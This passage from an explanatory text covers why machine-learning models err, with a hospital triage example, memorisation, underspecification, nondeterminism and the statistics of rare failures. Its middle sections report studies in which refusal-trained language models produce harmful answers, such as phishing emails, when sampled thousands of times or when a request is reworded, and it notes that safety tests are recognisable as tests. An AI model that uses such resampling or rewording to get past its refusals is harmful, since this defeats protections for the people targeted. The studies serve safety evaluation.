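A model may also fail on a case because its training data contained few similar ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common, and the many rare ones form the long tail of the data.

In one of his numerical examples, there are 50,000 groups, with the second most common half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent would be the only example from their group. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, about the same share of new cases would come from groups that were not in the training data.

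If a group has only one example, the model may have to memorise it. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised example $i$, which has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained with } i]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained without } i]$$

The probabilities refer to repeated training runs. If 95 per cent of the models trained with an example give it the right label, but only 10 per cent of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.85. Memorising such an example can help the model label new cases from the same group, but is useless if nothing like it ever recurs. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these two kinds of example when it has seen only one. Feldman proves that, with a long-tailed distribution, an algorithm must memorise both kinds to be as accurate as possible.

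This could explain the missed heart attack. Suppose the training data contained only one other man with a similar combination of details, and he had a pulled muscle, which his doctors correctly rated level 5. A model that memorised his case could give the same rating to the man having the heart attack. An investigator who found the earlier record would see an accurate description with the right label.

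Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this account by training 2,000 models on random selections of 70 per cent of the ImageNet training images, then comparing models trained with and without a particular image. For 1,462 test images (2.92 per cent), at least one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large.

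The experiment shows that a model's answer can depend heavily on one example out of more than a million. It does not show how often a memorised example causes an error, because it counted only training images that helped with other images of the same class. For the other 97 per cent of test images, no memorised image passed the threshold. Perhaps no single example affected whether the models were right about these images, or perhaps many examples each had a weak influence. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later research on language has supported Feldman's account, but memorisation can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

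A case can be rare even when each of its features is common. Suppose a patient's record contains 20 yes-or-no details, each true of half of all patients and independent of the others. These details can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so many combinations would be missing from the records of even a million patients. If an investigator checked the details of a patient with a missing combination one at a time, such as age, pulse and medication, each would look ordinary.

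Some models cannot learn certain combinations of features, however many examples they see. For example, a fast pulse might be a warning sign in a patient who has been resting, and a slow pulse in one who has just been running. Marx and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which 100 cases divide equally among the four possible combinations of two features. A linear model adds up separate points for each feature, so it must get at least one combination wrong. The four best linear models are each 75 per cent accurate, and each fails on a different combination. All the features matter and all the labels are right, but a quarter of the patients will get a wrong answer, and which patients those are depends on the model chosen.

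### Patterns that people cannot see

A model can learn from details that a person looking at the same data would never notice. Researchers discovered this partly by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, like the panda image that a model labelled a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such alterations work because models use "non-robust features", patterns that are very good predictors but easy to disturb and incomprehensible to people.

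In one experiment, researchers altered images so that a model misclassified them, then labeled each image with the wrong class the model had given it. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog to any person might be labeled "cat". The researchers then trained new models only on these images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the results, reports that these models did well on ordinary photographs that were not in their training data. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. When the researchers removed non-robust features from the training images, the resulting models were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

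For the triage model, such a pattern could come from the equipment. Suppose the electrocardiograph in the hospital's walk-in clinic leaves a faint trace of electrical noise in its recordings, and nearly all the clinic's patients have minor complaints. The noise would then be a good predictor of level 5, and the model could assign that level to a patient whose recording also shows a heart attack. A cardiologist would ignore the noise or not see it, and would wonder how anyone could overlook the heart attack.

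Researchers still dispute how much of a model's behaviour these hidden patterns explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them occur together with patterns that people do recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they first appear. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples depend on blind spots in one particular set of parameters rather than on predictive patterns. The difference matters when investigating an error, because retraining the model may remove such a blind spot, whereas a predictive pattern stays in the data for the next model to learn. Most of this research concerns deliberately altered images, so it shows that models can use hidden patterns but not how many everyday errors result from them.

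### Patients who look the same on paper

Some errors will remain however well the developers train the model, because patients with identical records can have different illnesses. Suppose 100 patients have the same features, and 90 of them have a minor complaint while 10 are having a heart attack. A model must give all 100 the same answer. It will be most accurate if it calls them all minor cases, and it will then miss 10 heart attacks. Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any model could reach with the given features the Bayes error:

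$$R^{*}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_{y}P(y\mid x)\Big]$$

For each input $x$, the best model picks the most likely label $y$ and is wrong whenever the true label is different. $R^{*}$ is the probability of this error, averaged over all inputs. In the group of 100 patients, the probability of error is 10 per cent. An investigator who searched the training data for similar records would find some labelled "urgent" and others labelled "minor", all correctly.

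Developers cannot avoid all these errors, but they can choose which kind to make. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are having heart attacks, and missing a heart attack does 100 times as much harm as examining a patient urgently for nothing. Calling every case minor produces 10 errors and 1,000 units of harm, while calling every case urgent produces 90 errors and 90 units of harm. A model trained only for accuracy will miss the 10 heart attacks because that produces fewer errors.

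The Bayes error also depends on the features, so another blood test might separate the two groups and remove most of the errors. The man in the example probably did not belong to such a group, because any emergency doctor would have recognised his heart attack from the electrocardiogram. But if the model received only his age, pulse and symptoms, those inputs may have matched those of many patients with harmless chest pain.

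### Retraining the triage model ten times

To narrow down the possibilities, the developers train the triage model ten more times with the same data and settings but new seeds. They then give each new model the record of the man with the heart attack.

If all ten models rate him as level 5, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data, features, model type or training method. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked suspicious lesions before photographing them, so the ink was a good predictor of cancer, and any model trained on those photographs could have used it to improve its accuracy. The triage developers should look for a similar clue in their own data and consider whether the model lacks an important feature or cannot represent the right combination of features.

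Ten failures do not prove that the data contain a mistake, or even that every future model would fail. If the true failure rate for this patient were 74 per cent, ten failures in a row would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. A slightly different training setting might also give a different result. D'Amour and colleagues say their own experiments underestimate underspecification because most of them varied only the seed, while developers make many other arbitrary choices.

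If only three of the ten models get the man wrong, the data and training method allow both answers, and which one a model gives depends partly on the seed. With only ten runs, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent.

This result does not clear the training data. A textbook heart attack with thousands of similar examples should come out right every time, so three failures suggest that the model has too little to go on for this particular man. More examples like him might settle the matter. Simply replacing the hospital's model with one of the seven that got him right would help the next patient with an identical record, but the new model would make errors of its own on other patients. (Combining the answers of all ten models is another possibility, and a later section discusses it.)

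The developers can learn more from the probabilities than from the final ratings. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends ambiguity and discrepancy to models that estimate risks, by counting the cases on which their estimates differ by at least a chosen amount. If all ten models estimated the man's chance of being an emergency at between 45 and 55 per cent, he was a borderline case for all of them, and small random differences led three of them to the wrong rating. If three models estimated it at 1 per cent and seven at 99 per cent, they are probably using different information.

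### Errors with no identifiable cause

Explanations like these can also serve as excuses. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that software companies escaped responsibility by treating bugs as inevitable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning has given developers more errors to describe as inevitable.

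Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, as its engineers promised. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can say they always expected 6 per cent of its answers to be wrong. If that does not satisfy the patient, they can call the miss a bug. They can also blame chance, because changing the order of the training examples can change how such a model behaves. Cooper and colleagues object that the margin of error results from people's decisions, not from a law of nature.

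They concede that some errors are more plausibly inherent in machine learning than bugs ever were in ordinary software. A developer who excuses an error by saying it has no identifiable cause could mean that no cause exists, that no single cause exists, or that nobody has found one, and we need to know which is meant before we can judge the excuse.

An error by a classifier like the triage model almost always has a cause. Once trained, the model is a fixed calculation that gives the same answer to the same record every time. Even an error that depends on the seed has a cause, and developers can normally reproduce it by training with that seed again. Chatbot errors come closer to real chance because chatbots generate words partly at random, but their developers decide how much randomness to allow. When classes overlap, the model errs because the records lack the information needed to tell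 a patient who had a heart attack from one who did not.

The error may well have no single cause. Suppose the triage model gives the man a level 5 because his score is 0.05 points past the threshold, and 60 training records each pushed it 0.01 points in that direction. Removing any six records would correct the error, but removing any one would not, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that none was responsible. The cause can also be a combination of the data and the seed, as it would be if only three of the ten retrained models made the error. The developers are still responsible, since they chose the data and decided what to test before they released the model.

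An error may have a cause that nobody has found yet, as Bing's "Portland or" mistake once did. If developers tell a hospital that they found no cause, the hospital should ask what they tried. Developers who only read the patient's record and looked through a few hundred training examples could easily have missed every cause described so far except an obvious labeling mistake.

Cooper and colleagues are right that an unavoidable error rate does not excuse a particular error. The triage developers could have retrained their model a few times before release and checked whether it always classified obvious heart attacks as urgent. The objection is weaker when no reasonable test would have revealed the error, because it is unfair to blame developers for what they could not have foreseen. For such cases Cooper and colleagues, like Rathkopf and Heinrichs, favour strict liability, which is compensation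 without proof of fault, paid by whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

People may also have grounds to complain about arbitrary errors, even from a model as accurate as anyone could build. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects the arbitrariness caused by randomness in machine learning with the legal idea that official decisions must not be arbitrary. A defendant among the 44 per cent in the COMPAS data could fairly ask why a court should use the model that counts against him when another, almost equally accurate, would not. Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as test error, so that affected people can contest such predictions.

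## Errors that appear by chance in generated output, and how to estimate their frequency

Unlike the triage model, a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the hospital also has a chatbot on its website, and a man types that he has crushing chest pain. The chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. It could give the same advice to thousands of other people who type the same words, and then tell the next person to rest and see a doctor on Monday.

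A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score $z_i$, or logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The chatbot's operator chooses $T$, the temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Suppose the answer can begin only with "Call" or "Rest", and at a temperature of 1 the odds against "Rest" are 10,000 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they are 100 million to 1, and at 2 only 100 to 1. If "Rest" comes up, the model continues from that word, so one unlucky draw may determine the advice that follows.

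*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a specified bad output. For the man's question, that chance is about one in 10,000. An elicitation probability describes the answers of a single finished model, whereas randomness in training affects which model the developers end up with.

### Variation at temperature zero

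At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this gives the same answer every time, including any mistakes, but in practice the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large language model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

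Rounding can make a chatbot answer the same prompt differently. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the chatbot at that moment.

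*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also blames rounding, but adds that the order of addition depends on the timing of parallel calculations inside the processor. Thinking Machines disputes the point about timing, because a language model's calculations normally give identical results when repeated with an identical batch. An experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports Thinking Machines. Running the same text by itself through a small model twice changed nothing, but running it in a batch of 32 changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent).

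All 62 changes happened where the top two tokens were almost tied, with logits less than 0.05 apart. Odds of 10,000 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 9.2, so rounding would not make the chatbot begin with "Rest". But a long answer has many steps, and one changed word can lead to a different continuation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 per cent of the model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed in at least one token when it produced them in a batch instead of alone.

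Yuan and colleagues found that such differences can affect whether the final answer is right. They tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In the worst case, a reasoning model's accuracy on a small set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation.

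Submitting the same query again at temperature 0 therefore may not reproduce a chatbot's error. Operators can prevent this kind of variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines kept the order of addition constant and got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, its fastest version of this method took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

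### The chance of missing a rare error

If each answer has a probability $p$ of being a severe error, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this chance for an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

| Number of answers | Chance of at least one severe error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
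| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a particular error, a test with 10,000 answers would miss the error 37 per cent of the time, and a developer who saw the clean result might wrongly conclude that the error never happens.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a test finds no errors. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $np$ is about 3, so after $n$ answers without an error, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 answers, that limit is 3 in 10,000. If the hospital's chatbot answers 200 questions a day, or 73,000 a year, an error rate at that limit would mean up to about 22 severe errors a year.

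Widely used chatbots need much larger tests. Jones and colleagues point out that a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' models answer billions a day. A severe error that occurred once in a million answers would happen about 1,000 times in a billion. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower than one in a million would take 3 million answers without that error. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

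Very different error rates can also produce a count of zero in $n$ samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that when the true rate is far below $1/n$, the measured rate will almost always be zero, whether the true rate is one in 10 billion or 10 billion times lower.

An overall error rate does not show whether the errors come from a few bad queries or from chance. Suppose a medical chatbot makes a severe error in one of every 10,000 answers. Every query might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the error, or one query in 10,000 might produce it every time and the rest never. In the first case, a tester could find the error by repeating any query often enough, and a patient who asked twice would almost certainly get good advice the second time. In the second case, repeating a query would help neither of them, and the tester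 would have to find a query that fails.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) investigated the first possibility. They gave 313 requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as one for a phishing email to steal bank details, to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The requests contained no tricks for getting around this training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another language model, the judge, scored the answers for harmfulness.

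| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about 5 of the 313 requests when it produced one greedy answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to about 232 (74 per cent) when it produced 10,000 answers to each. The second figure counts a request with a single harmful answer the same as one with thousands, so it doesn't mean that 74 per cent of the answers were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on the greedy test, but with 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to more of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did.

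With so many answers per request, even a rare mistake by the judge could matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63 per cent of the requests. The judge was a small language model trained for this task, and Angell and colleagues do not report checking its verdicts on these answers against human ones. However, the result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much of the other models' failure rates false alarms can explain. If false alarms were equally common on every model's answers, they would account for no more than about 18 per cent of requests. They could explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 per cent only if the judge wrongly flagged that model's harmless answers much more often than Olmo-3-7B's.

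A failed refusal is a different kind of mistake from bad medical advice, but models can also answer innocent questions wrongly by chance. Angell and colleagues include two answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a question about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. In one, the model reported finding no reliable information, while in the other it described the octopus as a real species living in coastal waters. All five models tested are small by current standards, so the experiment does not show how often the newest commercial chatbots make these mistakes.

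### Importance sampling

The brute-force test required 3.13 million answers from each model. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws answers from a second model that gives bad ones more often, then corrects for the difference. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the tested model gives answer $x$ to query $c$, let $q(x\mid c)$ be the same probability for the second model, and let $h(x)$ be 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other. The elicitation probability is then

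$$\sum_x p(x\mid c)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x\mid c)\,\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}\,h(x)$$

The two sides are equal because $q$ cancels. The right-hand side is an average over the second model's answers, in which each bad answer counts $p/q$ times. A researcher can estimate it from $k$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ drawn from the second model:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

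Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives a particular piece of dangerous advice with a probability of one in 10,000, and the second model gives it with a probability of one in ten. The advice has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 answers from the chatbot, but it appears about 100 times in 1,000 answers from the second model. Each appearance counts as 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities (0.0001/0.1), so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9.5 per cent of the true value. Sampling the chatbot directly would take about 1.1 million answers to reach the same precision.

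In practice, the savings are much smaller. Bad answers can be worded in many ways, and some wordings are far more probable under one model than the other, so a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with brute force. They could, for example, estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The second model must also be able to produce every bad answer the tested model could give, or the estimate will be too low.

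The comparison with brute force is less reliable for the rarest errors. If a query produces 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which no practical amount of plain sampling could confirm.

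Other methods estimate very low probabilities in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one output in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through eight thresholds, the probability of passing them all is one in 100 million. So far the method estimates only the chance that a particular token ranks highest, which is much simpler than judging a whole answer. The paper also notes that underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste investigators' time.

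Hospitals and regulators would usually need the developer's help to use importance sampling. Angell and colleagues built their second models from the parameters of the models they tested, and the companies behind most commercial chatbots keep their models' parameters secret.

### Small changes in wording

An accurate estimate for one query may not hold when the query is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19 per cent for one rewording of it.

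That example is the worst of 25 rewordings, but plain sampling confirmed the effect. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to each original and 100 to its worst rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the originals and 61 per cent of the rewordings. If the hospital tested its chatbot only on "crushing chest pain", it would learn little about how the chatbot answers "my chest feels tight".

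### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Developers cannot test every wording, so Jones and colleagues tried to predict how bad the worst queries would be after release from a much smaller test. They measure risk in several ways, of which two are most useful here. For $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$,

$$\text{worst-query risk}=\max_i p_i,\qquad \text{aggregate risk}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

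A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it is a bad output. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, and aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output if each query gets one answer. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, worst-query risk is only 0.01 per cent but aggregate risk is about 63 per cent. If one query produces a bad output half the time and the others never do, both risks are 50 per cent.

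Their forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

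$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ queries should be roughly the one that only a share $1/n$ of queries exceed, so setting $S=1/n$ gives the forecast $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$. (The sign of $b$ is reversed in the paper's version of this last formula.)

For example, suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent for the worst of 100 queries and 1 per cent for the worst of 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so multiplying the number of queries by ten multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds. Continuing the line gives 3.07 for 10,000 queries and 2.05 for 100,000, or elicitation probabilities of 4.6 and 12.9 per cent. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen none fail more than 1 per cent of the time would therefore have reason to expect the worst of 100,000 to fail more than 10 per cent of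 the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models. The forecasts, made by fitting a line to the ten worst test queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

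The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for the log-normal method. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer cannot know in advance which group a forecast will fall into. For aggregate risk, the average error with 1,000 test queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

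Most of these forecasts were for a proxy, the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues used it to save computation, but a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. They also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, while using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast was off by a factor of about 3. This result is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one model, at most 10,000 queries, and probabilities large enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

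Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries have an elicitation probability no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They measured $F$ on 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results for the other 70 per cent well. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which made the new queries easier to predict. With $F$ measured this way, the formula also cannot forecast elicitation probabilities above the highest one in the test, which is why Jones and colleagues used a straight line to extrapolate.

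### When deployment differs from the test

Every forecast described so far assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries differ. Their largest forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but a popular chatbot would need forecasts that cover a much larger multiple.

A rare type of query can ruin a forecast even if the mix of queries never changes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses the case in which a small share $\epsilon$ of queries belongs to a hidden group with its own pattern of risk. The chance that a test of $m$ queries contains none of them while a deployment of $N$ queries contains at least one is

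$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]\approx e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right)$$

Suppose one patient in 10,000 describes a heart attack in a combination of words that the chatbot handles badly. With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 real ones, there is a 90 per cent chance that the combination appears only after release. The ten highest scores in the test would then all come from ordinary queries, and a line could fit them perfectly without revealing the danger. If the test happened to include one or two of these rare queries, they could shift the line considerably, so two equally careful tests might give very different forecasts.

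Developers can make safety tests more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, criticises most safety tests because they cover too little, do not represent real use, and are usually recognisable as tests. The researchers took conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. Before measuring the results, they recorded predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour.

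According to a summary of the study, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less frequent 92 per cent of the time when the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. But predicting the direction of change is much easier than estimating a rate of one in a million, which still requires a very large sample even when conversations are replayed. The method also works less well when a model uses tools, because its behaviour then depends on files and online services that are hard to recreate.

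### False alarms and missed errors

People cannot read millions of answers, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. When severe errors are rare, most of the answers flagged by even a fairly accurate judge will be harmless. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a severe error, and the judge flags every severe error but also 1 per cent of harmless answers. In a million answers, it will flag 100 severe errors and 9,999 harmless answers, so 99 per cent of its flags will be wrong. The measured error rate will be 1.01 per cent, about 100 times the true rate.

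An excellent judge has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1 per cent of items break a rule and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about half of the judge's flags will be wrong.

Researchers can correct the measured rate if they know how often the judge errs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

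$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true rate, $p$ the share of answers the judge flags, $q_1$ the share of bad answers it flags, and $q_0$ the share of harmless answers it passes. With $p=0.010099$, $q_0=0.99$ and $q_1=1$, the formula gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

Researchers have to estimate $q_0$ by having people check some of the judge's verdicts. If they check 10,000 harmless answers and find 100 false alarms, the estimated false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That standard error is ten times the 0.01 per cent rate they want to measure. Reducing it to a fifth of that rate would take about 25 million checked answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell good answers from bad, because the denominator is then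 close to zero.

Judges can also miss most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that a judge of AI agents handling customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If a judge is known to catch one in five severe errors of every type, and it flags none of $n$ answers, the upper limit on the severe error rate is about $15/n$ instead of $3/n$. For 10,000 answers, that is about one in 667. But a judge may miss every error of a particular type, and *Catching One in Five* argues that a rate of zero from such a judge sets no limit unless people have independently checked some of the answers.

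For an error as rare as the chatbot's bad advice about chest pain, it is often better to have people read the answers that the judge flags. With the judge in the first example, they would read 10,099 answers instead of a million and find all 100 severe errors, which gives the true rate without correction. They would also have to read a sample of the answers the judge passed, to look for errors it missed, but if it had missed 100 severe errors among nearly a million answers, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one.

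## Tracing an error to its training examples

If all ten retrained triage models rate the man's heart attack as level 5, the training data may be the cause, but the developers cannot read every record. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, so the developers can start with the records that contributed most by that estimate.

Cadamuro and colleagues look for the smallest change to the training labels that would remove a bug, their word for a damaging or inexplicable error. They assume the fault lies in the training data rather than, for example, the choice of model.

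### The smallest change that removes an error

Let $\Delta$ be a list of changes to the training labels. Cadamuro and colleagues choose the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\text{Fixloss}(\Delta)+\lambda\cdot\text{Complexity}(\Delta)$$

Fixloss is the loss that remains on the misjudged case after retraining with the changed labels. Complexity is the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight size gets. A smaller change is easier for people to check and less likely to disrupt the model's other predictions.

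For most models, finding the best $\Delta$ exactly would mean retraining with every possible set of changes. Least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising the squared errors, is an exception because a formula gives the result of retraining. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the training inputs, changing the labels by $\Delta$ moves the prediction for a case $x^*$ by $a\Delta$, where $a=x^*(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}$. If the prediction is off by $r$, the best fix minimises

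$$(r-a\Delta)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\Delta_i|$$

Only the label with the largest $|a_i|$ then changes (unless there is a tie), because changing it by one unit moves the prediction furthest.

Suppose the truth is $y=x$, the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the recorded labels are 1, 2 and 9. Fitting $y=bx$ gives a slope of $b=(1+4+27)/14\approx2.29$. At $x=2$ the model predicts 4.57, which is 2.57 too high. The table shows how far each label would have to move, with the others fixed, to correct this prediction. The last column uses the labels 7, 2 and 3 instead, where the first is wrong.

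| Label | Effect on the prediction of raising it by 1 | Change needed with labels 1, 2, 9 | Change needed with labels 7, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | −18 | −6 |
| Second | 0.29 | −9 | −3 |
| Third | 0.43 | −6 | −2 |

With the labels 1, 2 and 9, the smallest fix lowers the third label by 6, to its true value of 3. (This assumes a tiny $\lambda$. A larger one makes the change slightly smaller.)

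With the labels 7, 2 and 3, the model predicts 2.86 at $x=2$. Correcting the faulty first label means lowering it by 6, but lowering the third label by 2 has the same effect on the prediction. The method makes the smaller change, so it lowers the third label from 3 to 1, even though 3 was correct. Two of the three labels are now wrong, but the new model has a slope of exactly 1 and is right for every $x$, which shows that the smallest fix can remove an error completely without revealing its cause.

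The effects in the table depend on the inputs, not the labels, so the smallest fix for this model is always a change to the third label. The method found the wrong label in the first case only because it happened to be the third. The ranking shows which labels most affect an error, but someone still has to check whether they are wrong.

The Bing team did this with "Portland or". Cadamuro and colleagues print five of the training examples that their tool ranked as most influential. Three shortened a query harmfully ("Dayton-TN" to "Dayton", "Cascadia,OR" to "cascadia" and "F-statistics" to "statistics") but were labeled "Perfect". The other two were labeled "Bad", which the developers did not dispute. All five scores lay between 0.928 and 0.958, and one of the two undisputed examples ranked second, so the scores did not separate right labels from wrong ones. The list was short enough for the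 developers to see what the mislabeled examples had in common and trace them to one file. Correcting the file and retraining removed the error and improved the model overall.

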